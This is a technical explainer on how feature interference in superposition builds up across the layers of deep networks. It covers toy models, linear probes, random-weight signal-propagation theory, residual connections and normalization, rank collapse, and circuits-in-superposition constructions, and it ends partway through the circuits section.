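# How feature interference builds up with depth, and what it means for claims of linear representation

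## Features, superposition and interference in a layered network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. After each layer, the network's state is a list of numbers called the *activation vector*. The length of this list, D, is the width of the layer, and in a large language model it is several thousand. Researchers usually describe an activation vector as a mixture of *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a word being a surname. Useful properties of text seem to far outnumber the available dimensions. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features have to share space, and each active feature disturbs the reading of the others. A deep network has dozens of layers, each working from the output of the one before, so the disturbance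 could build up, level off or disappear along the way.

### Features as directions

Current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, rather than replacing the activation vector. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) points out that when each addition is small relative to the sum, neighbouring states are nearly the same vector whatever the layer computes. Any error a layer adds also stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Transformers also apply *normalization* (LayerNorm or one of its variants), which rescales the vector to a standard size before or after a layer. Rescaling multiplies signal and error by the same factor, so it cannot reduce the error relative to the signal. It does make later layers respond to an error's share of the whole vector rather than its absolute size.

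The usual picture of how features sit in this vector comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the D-dimensional space, and the activation vector is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i on this input and is zero for most features most of the time. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to activation vector is linear.

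A space of D dimensions has room for at most D directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores m > D features must therefore use some directions that overlap, which is called *superposition*. This overlap is clear at the output of a language model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own direction. The evidence is weaker for the middle layers, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) call it "only indirect" in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. It comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, many of which people can interpret.

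The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are, following Smith (2024). The evidence for and against the two forms is very different, and much of the dispute over the hypothesis depends on which form is meant.

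To test whether a layer holds a given property, researchers commonly fit a *linear probe*. They collect the layer's activation vectors for many inputs, label the inputs, and train a linear classifier or regression to predict the labels. The probe learns a direction b and makes its prediction from the number b·h, where h is the activation vector. The best b need not be the feature's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy" directions that overlap in a plane, where a cat probe at right angles to the happy direction responds to cat but not to happy. This works for any two features whose directions do not lie along the same line, but when a million features share a few thousand dimensions, no probe can be at right angles to all the other features' directions.

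### How large the interference is in one layer

Take the simplest way of reading feature i, along its own direction (of length 1). The reading is

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal. The sum is the *interference*, the unwanted contribution of other active features. To put a size on it, suppose:

1. exactly k of the m features are active, each with value 1, and the rest are 0;
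2. the feature directions are random unit vectors, independent of which features are active.

The dot product of two random unit vectors in D dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/D, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/D. An inactive feature's reading is a sum of k such dot products, one for each active feature, so its variance is k/D and its standard deviation is √(k/D). An active feature's reading is 1 plus nearly the same noise, which comes from the other k − 1 active features.

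Take k = 50 active features, D = 4,000 dimensions and m = one million features in total. A single overlap is about 0.016, and fifty together give a standard deviation of √(50/4,000), or 0.11. That is small beside a signal of 1, but with almost a million inactive features, some readings will be much larger. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of these readings for Gaussian random directions. Given the length of the activation vector, the inactive readings are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the largest is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations. Here that is 5.3 standard deviations, or 0.59. (The formula is a limit for very large m and runs a little high here; the matching normal quantile gives 0.53.) If a feature is counted as present whenever its reading passes 0.5, about four absent features will pass on each input.

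The threshold works better above the midpoint, since there are a million chances of a false alarm and only fifty of a miss. At 0.65, false alarms become very rare, misses become slightly more common, and the whole layer makes about one mistake in twenty inputs. This is consistent with the width requirements given by Li and colleagues. A threshold of one half needs a width of about 8k ln m, which is 5,500 here. A well-placed threshold needs k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))², about 3,200, and a width of 4,000 lies between the two.

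In these formulas, the largest false reading depends much more on the number of active features than on the number stored. Increasing the stored features from one million to ten million would raise it from 0.59 to 0.63, while quadrupling the active features would double it.

Training can reduce the average squared overlap between feature directions only slightly below that of random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classical bound, which states that for m unit vectors in D dimensions, the squared overlaps between distinct vectors add up to at least m(m − D)/D. With the numbers above, the average squared overlap can be no more than half a percent below the random value of 1/D. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds that random directions are also essentially as good as optimal ones at limiting the largest overlaps, at any practical width.

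Training can still affect which features overlap, so the second assumption matters. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that interference behaves like noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but that features that tend to occur together can be arranged so that their overlaps reinforce the signal. By chance or through an adversary's choice, the active features may instead be the ones whose directions are closest to that of some absent feature. Li and colleagues show that the interference then grows in proportion to k rather than √k. In the example, the fifty worst-placed features would together push an absent feature's reading above 3. So √(k/D) is a fair estimate of interference for a typical input with unrelated features, but it is not an upper bound.

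### Filtering small readings with a bias and a ReLU

The first clear account of how a network can live with interference came from the 2022 toy models. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic and Harvard, trained a very small network to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of learned offsets (the bias), and the ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the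 network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues explained the difference using the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If only feature i is active, with value 1, every other feature j adds a penalty proportional to ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². When the bias is zero, negative interference (wⱼ·wᵢ < 0) adds no penalty. A negative bias also removes the penalty for small positive interference.

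The pentagon shows both effects. Suppose its five directions have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1. The readouts for the two far corners are −0.81, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The readouts for the two near corners are +0.31, and a bias of −0.31 brings them to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.69, unless larger weights make up the difference, and it reduces the readout of a weakly active feature to zero.

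The same filter works on the larger example. If the next step copied all million readings, the squared errors on the inactive features would add up to about 12,500, against a total squared signal of 50. A bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU sets all but about four of the inactive readings to zero and leaves those four at around 0.02. A hard threshold that rounds everything above 0.5 up to 1 would turn the same four into full-sized false features. The active features come out near 0.5, and doubling them restores the signal but also doubles their noise, from 0.11 to 0.22. Total squared error still falls from 12,500 to about 2.5, and nearly all of the benefit comes from setting inactive features to zero.

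This is the simplest case of *error correction*, a step that pushes a disturbed activation back towards its undisturbed value. Later toy models also use it. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses a fixed random projection with a learned bias and a ReLU, and describes the ReLU as the error-correcting part. But the toy network has one output neuron for every feature. A real layer of width 4,000 has far too few neurons to give each of a million features its own, so it cannot filter each feature separately and pass on the clean values. The toy model compresses its features only once, so it does not show whether a deep network can get a similar effect with far fewer neurons.

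### Noise, propagation and readability

Even if features overlap, we need further evidence to conclude that errors must grow with depth, and separate evidence to conclude that a probe in a late layer cannot be trusted.

The estimate √(k/D) gives the noise in a single layer when feature directions are random, and toy networks show what training does when the true features are known. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so both k and m are guesses. Sparse autoencoders and related dictionary methods estimate the feature directions, and therefore their overlap.

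What happens in later layers to an error made in an earlier one? A useful quantity here is the *perturbation gain* χ, the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of a small disturbance, on average. Suppose every layer adds fresh interference of squared size e, unrelated to what came before. After L layers the total is

e(1 + χ + χ² + … + χᴸ⁻¹).

Over 40 layers, that comes to just under 10e if χ is 0.9, 40e if χ is exactly 1, and more than 440e if χ is 1.1. Each layer adds the same noise in all three cases, so measuring one layer's noise is not enough to predict how error builds up across the network. Treating χ as constant is also a simplification, because a filter like the ReLU above removes small errors and lets large ones through.

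An experiment on a single layer can completely miss how error propagates between layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a theoretical post on packing many small networks into one large one, separates the error caused by overlap within a layer from the error carried over from the previous layer. In its construction, the carried-over error is zero in the first layer and the largest error from the second layer on. The evidence on propagation therefore comes from theory about networks with many layers, toy networks deep enough to show the effect, and perturbation experiments on trained models. For example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim altered the residual stream of six language models at an early layer and measured how much the activations changed at the second-to-last layer.

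Whether a probe can still read a feature depends on the probe as much as on the noise. In the example with a million features, a threshold of 0.5 produces four false alarms per input across the whole layer. A probe for one particular feature makes that mistake only about four times in a million inputs, so it would look perfect when tested. A researcher probing for one feature may therefore miss interference that is serious for a network using all of its features at once.

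A linear probe can also score poorly on a feature that is present and easy for the next layer to extract. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two rare, independent features stored in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder recovers both features except when they occur together, which becomes a negligible fraction of their appearances as they get rarer. A linear decoder explains at most half of the variance of either feature, because h varies equally with both. Garg and colleagues show fairly exactly how wide a layer must be for linear readout to work for every combination of active features.

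Layer-by-layer probing studies give direct evidence of whether a property is readable at each layer. They give only weak evidence about propagation, because a network may recompute a property in layer 20 after the version from layer 5 has become unreadable, and a probe on layer 20 would score well whether the property was recomputed or carried forward. A good score also doesn't establish that the network uses the property. Lee and colleagues stress that establishing use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes to match.

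## How untrained networks amplify or shrink a perturbation

The perturbation gain χ has an exact formula for very wide networks with random weights. Researchers developed the theory mainly to learn why some very deep networks train and others do not, since every network starts out with random weights. The theory is also a useful baseline for interference. Random weights do nothing to protect one feature from another, so the theory describes how depth affects an error that the network does not correct.

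### The gain of one random layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied a plain stack of layers without residual connections. Each layer turns one vector of neuron inputs, h, into the next:

h′ = Wφ(h) + b.

Here φ is the activation function that each neuron applies to its input, such as the ReLU or the S-shaped tanh, W is a D × D matrix of weights, and b is a list of biases. The weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/D, and the biases have variance σ_b². Each entry of h′ is a sum of many random terms, so in a wide layer the entries follow a normal distribution. Their variance, q, changes from one layer to the next as

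q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. With tanh, q often settles at a fixed value within about four layers.

Now add a small perturbation u to h. The output of neuron j changes by φ′(hⱼ)uⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Entry i of the next vector changes by the sum of Wᵢⱼφ′(hⱼ)uⱼ over all j. Because the weights are independent, the cross terms cancel on average, and the expected square of this change is σ_w²/D times the sum of φ′(hⱼ)²uⱼ². Adding up all D entries removes the 1/D. If the perturbation is spread over many neurons, the squared slopes average out too, which leaves

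χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²].

The gain therefore depends on the size of the weights and on how steep the activation function is where the neurons operate. If χ is below 1, small perturbations die out, and the network is in the *ordered* regime. If χ is above 1, they grow exponentially with depth, and the network is *chaotic*. The boundary χ = 1 is called the *edge of chaos*.

In a chaotic tanh network, the exponential growth lasts only while the perturbation is small. Poole and colleagues show that the correlation between any two inputs approaches a fixed value below 1, typically after about 20 layers. The error has stopped growing by then because the perturbed vector is no closer to the original than the vector for a completely different input would be.

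In the ordered regime, the network shrinks the difference between two inputs at the same rate as noise, since both are perturbations, so the shrinking does not work as error correction. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, describe this with a depth scale, ξ = −1/ln χ, which is the number of layers over which a squared difference falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). At χ = 0.9 the depth scale is 9.5 layers, and after 24 layers only 8% of the squared difference between two similar inputs remains. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, which would be 57 layers at χ = 0.9. In deeper networks, too little information about the input got through.

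Their theory assumes an activation function with bounded output, which excludes the ReLU, but the ReLU is simple enough that we can calculate χ directly. Its slope is 1 for the half of the neurons with positive input and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2. The average squared output is also halved, so without biases the variance q is multiplied by σ_w²/2 as well, and the signal and the perturbation scale together. Doubling every weight then quadruples χ but doesn't change the relative error, so we can't determine from χ alone whether a ReLU network is losing information.

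Larger differences behave less well. For a ReLU layer without biases, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, use a known formula that turns the correlation ρ between two inputs into

f(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and 0.87 after ten. A tiny perturbation keeps almost the same relative size over those ten layers, while the inputs that the network has to tell apart move closer together.

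### Fresh noise at every layer

Interference can enter at every layer, so following a single disturbance from the input is not enough. If each layer adds unrelated noise of squared size e, the sum from the previous section simplifies to

e(1 − χᴸ)/(1 − χ),

or simply Le when χ = 1. For a 24-layer network the total is about 9e at χ = 0.9, 24e at χ = 1 and 88e at χ = 1.1. At 0.9 the total can never pass 10e, however deep the network, and the first twelve layers contribute only 22% of it. At 1.1 they contribute 76%, because their noise has had the longest time to grow.

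This sum treats e as constant, which suits faulty hardware better than interference. Interference consists of contributions from other active features, so it grows and shrinks with the signal. Suppose instead that each layer multiplies the squared signal by g and adds noise equal to a fixed fraction ε of it. The ratio r of squared noise to squared signal then changes as

r′ = (χ/g)r + ε.

In a ReLU network without biases, g equals χ, so the ratio rises by ε at every layer and reaches 24ε after 24 layers, for weights of any size.

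In the earlier example with 50 active features and 4,000 dimensions, overlap gave each reading a noise variance of 0.0125. If every layer added that much unrelated noise to each reading and filtered none of it, the variance after 24 layers would be 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.55, compared with 0.11 for one layer. About 18% of the absent features would then pass a threshold of 0.5. With a million features, such a representation would be useless, so a deep network that computes with this much superposition must either avoid adding the noise or remove some of it.

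Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons each time the network processes an input, is a real case of fresh noise. Schoenholz and colleagues considered two copies of the same input with different neurons switched off. Without biases, switching off 1% of the neurons lowers the correlation between the copies from 1 to 0.99 in one layer. No choice of weights makes the copies identical again, so the edge of chaos disappears. In their training tests, even this small amount of dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

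Researchers have studied noisy neurons more directly because they hope to build neural networks from analogue parts, such as lasers. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, began with a network in which every neuron takes the plain average of the previous layer. Averaging over 200 neurons nearly cancels noise that differs between neurons. The remaining noise is shared by the whole layer, and each layer multiplies its squared size by the squared slope of the activation function, here a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1). In simulations of up to 12 layers, the noise stayed near the level of a single neuron as long as the slope never exceeded 1. With a maximum slope of 1.5, it grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Steeper sigmoids made it level off at a higher value and in fewer layers.

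Semenova and colleagues conclude that noise accumulation is generally bounded, and that a slope below 1 stops it entirely. But bounded noise doesn't guarantee that the network preserves information about its input. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as a neuron's average output divided by its standard deviation over repeated runs of the same input, so a neuron that gave roughly 0.5 for every input would score well and carry no information. A slope below 1 also shrinks the differences between inputs, just as the ordered regime does.

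The slope condition also depends on the averaging weights. For trained networks, the formula multiplies the incoming noise by the number of neurons, the mean squared weight and the mean squared slope. The product of these three factors is χ with measured weights in place of random ones. Large weights can raise this product above 1 even where the slope is small. The formula closely predicted the output noise of three trained networks, two that classified images and one that predicted a chaotic time series. These networks test the formula well, but they had only two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), so they show little about what happens at depth.

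In a follow-up, *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) added noise to one hidden layer at a time in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When the noise entered after the activation function, accuracy suffered most from noise in the first hidden layer. They attribute this to amplification by the later weight matrices. In a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the number of neurons times the mean squared weight is 13 from the first hidden layer to the second, and 17 from the second to the third.

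Those figures leave out the activation function. The slope of their sigmoid is at most 1/4, so each hidden layer also divides the squared noise by at least 16. The gains for small noise are then at most 0.83 and 1.06. In their widest network, with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons, the gains are at most 0.56 and 0.32, yet early noise still did the most damage. Growth in the absolute size of the noise is very unlikely to be the reason. Either the useful signal shrinks even faster than the noise, or part of the noise lies along directions that the trained weights amplify. Measuring accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

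The small slope does explain their other main result, that noise entering before the activation function does much less harm than equally strong noise entering after it. The sigmoid shrinks the noise that enters before it. Wider layers were also more robust, since the next layer averages over more neurons.

### Residual connections and normalization

A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so h′ = h + F(h), where F is the layer's own computation. A perturbation u becomes u plus the change in F. With random weights that change has no preferred direction relative to u, so the squared sizes add:

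χ = 1 + A, with A = σ_w² E[φ′²].

The gain can no longer fall below 1, because the stream carries every error forward at full size. The variance also grows, from q to q + B, where B = σ_w² E[φ²] + σ_b² is the variance of the layer's output. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) derives these rules for networks with and without normalization. Like several of the studies below, it works with gradients, the derivatives that training sends backwards through the network. Gradients pass through the same layers in reverse, so in this theory the average squared gain is the same in both directions.

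How fast a perturbation grows depends on the activation function. With a ReLU and no biases, A is σ_w²/2 and B is q times σ_w²/2. At σ_w² = 2, a common setting, the signal and the perturbation both double at every layer, so after 24 layers both are nearly 17 million times larger and their ratio is unchanged. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) found that gradients grew exponentially in only one of their designs, a residual network with a second weight matrix after the ReLU. Growth is slower with tanh. Its output is bounded, so each layer adds at most a fixed amount to q, which grows in proportion to the number of layers, l. As the neuron inputs spread out, a smaller share of them, about 1/√l, falls where tanh is steep. The gain at each layer is then 1 + c/√l for some constant c, and the product over many layers grows like the exponential of √l, which is slower than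 exponential growth in l but faster than any power of l.

Most current language models normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it, and add the layer's output to the unnormalized stream. This arrangement is *pre-norm* (or pre-LayerNorm). The layer now sees an input of variance 1 at every depth, so its output always has the same variance B, and the stream grows as

q_l = q₀ + Bl.

Normalization also divides the perturbation by √q before the layer sees it. The layer's response therefore adds A/q times the squared perturbation instead of A times, and the gain is

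χ_l = 1 + A/q_l.

Since ln(1 + A/q) is close to A/q when q is large, the logarithm of the total gain is roughly the sum of A/(q₀ + Bl) over the layers, which is (A/B) ln(q_L/q₀). Over L layers, then, the squared perturbation grows by a factor of about

(q_L/q₀)^(A/B).

This is a power of depth, because q_L grows in proportion to L. Doshi and colleagues show that this holds for any initial weight size. The gain starts above 1 and approaches 1 by itself, as each layer contributes a smaller share of a growing sum.

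The power law holds only when the residual connection has full strength. If the network multiplies the stream by a number μ below 1 at each layer, the variance levels off at B/(1 − μ²). The gain is then μ² + (1 − μ²)A/B at every layer, and perturbations grow or shrink exponentially again. Doshi and colleagues trained image classifiers of 100 blocks with μ = 1 and μ = 0.5. The classifiers with μ = 1 trained well from a range of initial weights, while those with μ = 0.5 trained well only from weights close to the critical value.

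Dividing the perturbation's power law by the growth of the stream shows that the relative squared error changes by a factor of (q_L/q₀)^(A/B − 1), so as the stream grows, the relative error rises if A is larger than B and falls if A is smaller. For a ReLU without biases, A and B are equal, and the relative error stays constant. For tanh without biases, the average squared slope is 0.464 and the average squared output is 0.394, so A/B is 1.18 and the relative error rises slowly. If the stream's variance grows 25-fold, the relative squared error grows by a factor of 1.8. Biases increase B but not A, which lowers the relative error.

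Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), has a similar effect. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, extended the calculation to transformers in which attention alternates with ordinary ReLU layers. With random weights, each token draws about equally on all the others. Errors that differ from token to token then average out, so attention adds variance to the stream and almost no perturbation. In Alekseev's formula the exponent A/B becomes

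ζ = ½σ₂₁²/(½σ₂₁² + σ_OV²),

where σ₂₁² measures the weights of the ReLU layers and σ_OV² those of attention. It cannot exceed 1. For the standard initial weights of the vision transformer in Alekseev's experiments, ζ is 2/3. If the stream's variance grows eightfold, the squared perturbation grows only fourfold, and the relative squared error halves. An error common to all tokens would not average out, so it would not get this benefit.

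The same reasoning extends to fresh noise. Suppose a fraction ε of each layer's squared output is noise. Per layer, the stream gains B in signal. It gains εB in new noise, plus Ar from the layer's response to the noise already there, where r is again the ratio of squared noise to squared signal. The ratio stops changing when (Ar + εB)/B equals r, which gives

r = ε/(1 − A/B).

With A/B = 2/3, the ratio levels off at 3ε, however deep the network is. With A = B, it keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the variance, and reaches about 3.2ε after the variance increases 25-fold. A plain ReLU stack of 24 layers would reach 24ε, because every layer recomputes the whole vector and adds new noise to all of it, whereas a residual layer disturbs the stream only through what it adds.

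These ratios compare the noise with the whole stream, which may be the wrong comparison for a particular feature. If the first layer writes a feature and no later layer strengthens it, the feature stays the same size while the stream grows. The noise then grows with depth relative to that feature, even when it shrinks as a share of the stream.

Normalization causes the power law. Some recent transformers replace it with a function such as tanh(αh), applied to each number in the vector separately. Alekseev shows that the perturbation then grows like the exponential of the square root of depth, as in the tanh residual networks above. The stream grows at the same rate as before, but the function's average squared slope falls only as 1/√q, compared with 1/q for normalization. In a vision transformer of 128 blocks (each with one attention layer and one ReLU layer), the predicted amplification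 for ordinary photographs was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value in the middle and late blocks.

Alekseev also trained both versions. Transformers with an S-shaped replacement for normalization learned more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed to train, while the pre-norm version learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. With a smaller α, training failed only at greater depths, but a very small α slowed learning. Alekseev ran each setting once, usually for 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the results support the general trend more than any exact boundary.

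### When token representations become alike

The original transformer and the language model BERT normalize the stream after adding each layer's output. This *post-norm* arrangement returns the variance to 1 at every layer, so the sum never grows large enough to dilute a new contribution. Each layer multiplies the relative squared error by the same factor, (1 + A)/(1 + B), so the error changes exponentially with depth.

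With standard vision transformer weights, a ReLU layer has A = B = 0.19, so in a post-norm network it leaves the relative squared error unchanged. An attention layer has B = 0.09 and almost no A once the tokens are similar to one another, so each block multiplies the error by about 0.91, and only about 1% remains after 48 blocks. In a pre-norm network with the same weights and a starting variance of 1, about 40% would remain. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that gradients shrink or grow exponentially with depth in post-norm transformers, while the variance of the residual stream grows only linearly in pre-norm transformers.

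A design that removes 99% of the error does so by averaging away the errors that differ from token to token, and the same averaging removes the differences between the tokens themselves. In the limit, all tokens end up with the same vector, which is called *rank collapse* because the matrix of token vectors then has rank one. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that rank collapse also blocks learning. When all tokens are identical, attention gives the same output whichever of them it selects, so the gradients of the query and key weights, which control the selection, vanish.

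Residual connections slow the collapse down. Earlier work had shown that they prevent it at any finite depth, but Noci and colleagues found that tokens still become closely aligned within a few layers, and that the alignment is complete in the limit of infinite depth. They propose making each layer's contribution smaller in deeper networks, by multiplying the output of every layer by a number proportional to 1/√L. The squared contribution is then proportional to 1/L, and over the whole network the variance grows by something like

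(1 + 1/L)ᴸ,

which stays below e at any depth. For 24 layers it is 2.7, where unscaled layers that each double the variance would give 17 million. The same bound applies to the gain of a perturbation. Noci and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer with linear layers and no normalization, that this scaling approximately preserves both the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them.

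Kedia and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1,000 layers with a related scheme. It sets the squared contribution of each layer to a small constant divided by the number of layers, and shrinks the residual stream slightly to compensate. Branch scaling keeps errors bounded by letting each layer change the stream less. It does not detect errors, and an early one stays in the stream at nearly full size.

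Noise can even help counteract rank collapse. In the theory of Kedia and colleagues, dropout keeps the correlation between tokens at a stable value below 1 because it disturbs each token differently, restoring some of the variety that attention averages away. But this variety is random and carries no information about the text.

So far attention has been a plain average, which is only accurate when the initial query and key weights are small. Giorlandino and Goldt give a more exact treatment by borrowing a model of disordered materials from physics. They measure the scale of these weights by a number β and find a sharp threshold at

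β_c = √(2/(q(q − p))),

where q is the average squared length of the token vectors and p their average overlap, both divided by the width. For unrelated tokens of standard size the threshold is √2. Below it, attention spreads evenly over the sequence and the tokens collapse into one another. Above it, each token attends to a handful of others that the random weights happen to pick out. The tokens remain different, but the network is stuck with an arbitrary pattern and trains badly, a failure known as *entropy collapse*.

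Residual connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights together with strong residual connections. When they tested their prediction on 60-layer BERT models, those that started in either kind of collapse failed to train. In their calculations, rank collapse sets in much later with pre-norm than with post-norm. The theory best fits models like BERT, in which every token can attend to the whole text. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the collapse mainly affects tokens late in a long sequence.

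### Random weights and superposition noise

All of these results assume that layers are very wide. In a layer of D neurons, the averages in the formulas fluctuate by a relative amount of about 1/√D, which is 1.6% for 4,000 neurons. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), finite width moves the edge of chaos to a somewhat larger weight variance, though researchers still dispute how it affects a pair of inputs. Doshi and colleagues find that the corrections become prominent when depth is comparable to width. A language model has dozens of layers and thousands of dimensions, so finite width is probably the theory's least serious limitation here.

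A more serious problem is that χ is an average over directions. Even for a wide random matrix whose average squared gain is 1, the squared gain along particular directions ranges from 0 to 4, and this range widens with depth. A random perturbation spreads over these directions, so it gets the average gain. But if interference makes an absent "French" feature read 0.3, the next layer receives much the same input as if the feature were weakly present. A trained layer that uses this feature has weights that respond to its direction, so it may amplify the error more than a random perturbation of the same size. It may also amplify the error less, if it has learned to ignore weak readings.

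Random networks cannot filter out faint readings in this way. The filter in the toy models worked because its threshold sat in a gap between the noise and the signal. In a random network, the neuron inputs follow a normal distribution, which has no gap. Some neurons are always close to the point where the ReLU switches on, so a small error changes their output just as a small difference in the input would. This lack of structure is why random networks treat signal and noise alike in the results above. Designed weights can create such gaps and maintain them from layer to layer.

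Training could do the same, but we can't determine whether it does from random-weight theory. Some of the theory's predictions still hold after training. Kedia and colleagues found that the stream of a 48-layer pre-norm model still grew linearly after 100,000 training steps, and that the gradients of a 64-layer model with 30 billion parameters still followed the predicted curve after 150,000. But these are totals over all directions, and a network could match them closely even if errors along its feature directions grew or shrank quite differently. To measure what happens to those errors, researchers have to perturb trained models in directions they choose.

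## Calculating interference when many small circuits share one deep network

Designed weights can keep a gap between noise and signal, but this takes up neurons that could be used for something else. In 2024, *Some costs of superposition* argued that noise would probably grow with every layer unless something corrected it, but did not settle how much of the network the correction would need. Two posts tried to calculate this for a large network that contains many small ones, called *circuits*. *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave each circuit its own random directions in a residual stream. Its estimate for one layer was sound, but a reader pointed out that the noise grew too much over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) changed the design and calculated the errors layer by layer.

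### Copying each circuit neuron onto several network neurons

The large network is a plain stack of L layers, each with D neurons and a ReLU. It has to do the work of T circuits, which are also stacks of L layers but have only d neurons per layer. From one layer to the next, circuit t computes

a′ = ReLU(wₜa),

where a is the list of its d activations and wₜ is a d × d matrix of weights. The circuits have Td neurons per layer between them, which is more than D, so they have to share. On any one input, only z of the circuits are active.

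*Rotations in superposition*, a later numerical test of the calculation, uses D = 1,000, d = 4, T = 557 and z = 1, among other values. If every circuit had its own neurons, the network would have room for 250 circuits. The 557 circuits together have 2,228 neurons per layer, or about 2.2 for every neuron in the network.

The design splits each layer into d blocks, here four blocks of 250 neurons. A circuit's first neuron goes into the first block, its second into the second block, and so on. This stops neurons of the same circuit, which are often active together, from interfering with one another. Within its block, each circuit neuron has S copies (six in the example), and the next layer averages them to get its value. The design spaces the copies so that any two circuits share at most one network neuron per block.

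This rule limits a block of 250 neurons to 2,075 circuits, because the block contains 31,125 pairs of neurons and each circuit uses 15 pairs that no other circuit can use. The post's prime-number spacing method fits 557. With 557 circuits, each network neuron serves about 13 of them. Any two circuits have a 14.4% chance (6 × 6/250) of sharing a neuron, so each circuit has about 80 neighbours.

The weight matrix of the large network is a sum of T terms, one for each circuit. Each term averages the circuit's copies in one layer, multiplies the average by wₜ, and writes the product to the circuit's copies in the next layer. The design reshuffles the positions at every layer, so each circuit's neighbours change from layer to layer.

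The calculation makes four assumptions about the circuits:

1. Only a few are active at once, with z far below D/d.
2. All the neurons of an inactive circuit have the value zero.
3. A small error in an inactive circuit's activations has no effect on its activations in the next layer.
4. The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

Most of the error suppression comes from the third assumption, which describes the same filter as in the toy models. The assumption could not hold in general without a negative bias, because if an error of one sign lowers a neuron's input, the opposite error raises it. Many useful circuits don't initially satisfy the assumption. For example, a circuit that rotates a vector turns a small error into an equally small error in another direction. Adding two neurons that track whether the circuit is on can make it satisfy the assumption. In *Rotations in superposition*,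 these neurons remove any error below 0.25 in the on/off value.

### How noise gets back into the active circuits

Suppose the active circuit has an activation of size 1. A neighbouring inactive circuit should read zero, but one of its six copies contains the active circuit's value, so it reads 1/6. The other inactive circuits correctly read zero. The fraction of inactive circuits that are neighbours is 0.144, so the mean squared error over all inactive circuits is 0.144 × 1/36, or 0.004.

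In general, the chance of sharing is S²d/D and the squared error of a neighbour is 1/S². The S² cancels, which leaves d/D. With z active circuits whose values are unrelated, the squared errors add, and the typical error in an inactive circuit is

√(zd/D),

or 0.063 in the example. This *overlap error* has the same form as the interference √(k/D) between random directions, with zd active neurons in place of k. An active circuit picks up the same kind of error from the other z − 1 active circuits, and none if it is the only one.

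Overlap is the only source of error in layer 1, and the designer can avoid this error by choosing an input encoding that lets the network carry out the first step of every circuit exactly. From layer 2 onward, each layer also receives the previous layer's errors. This *propagation error* is larger than the overlap error.

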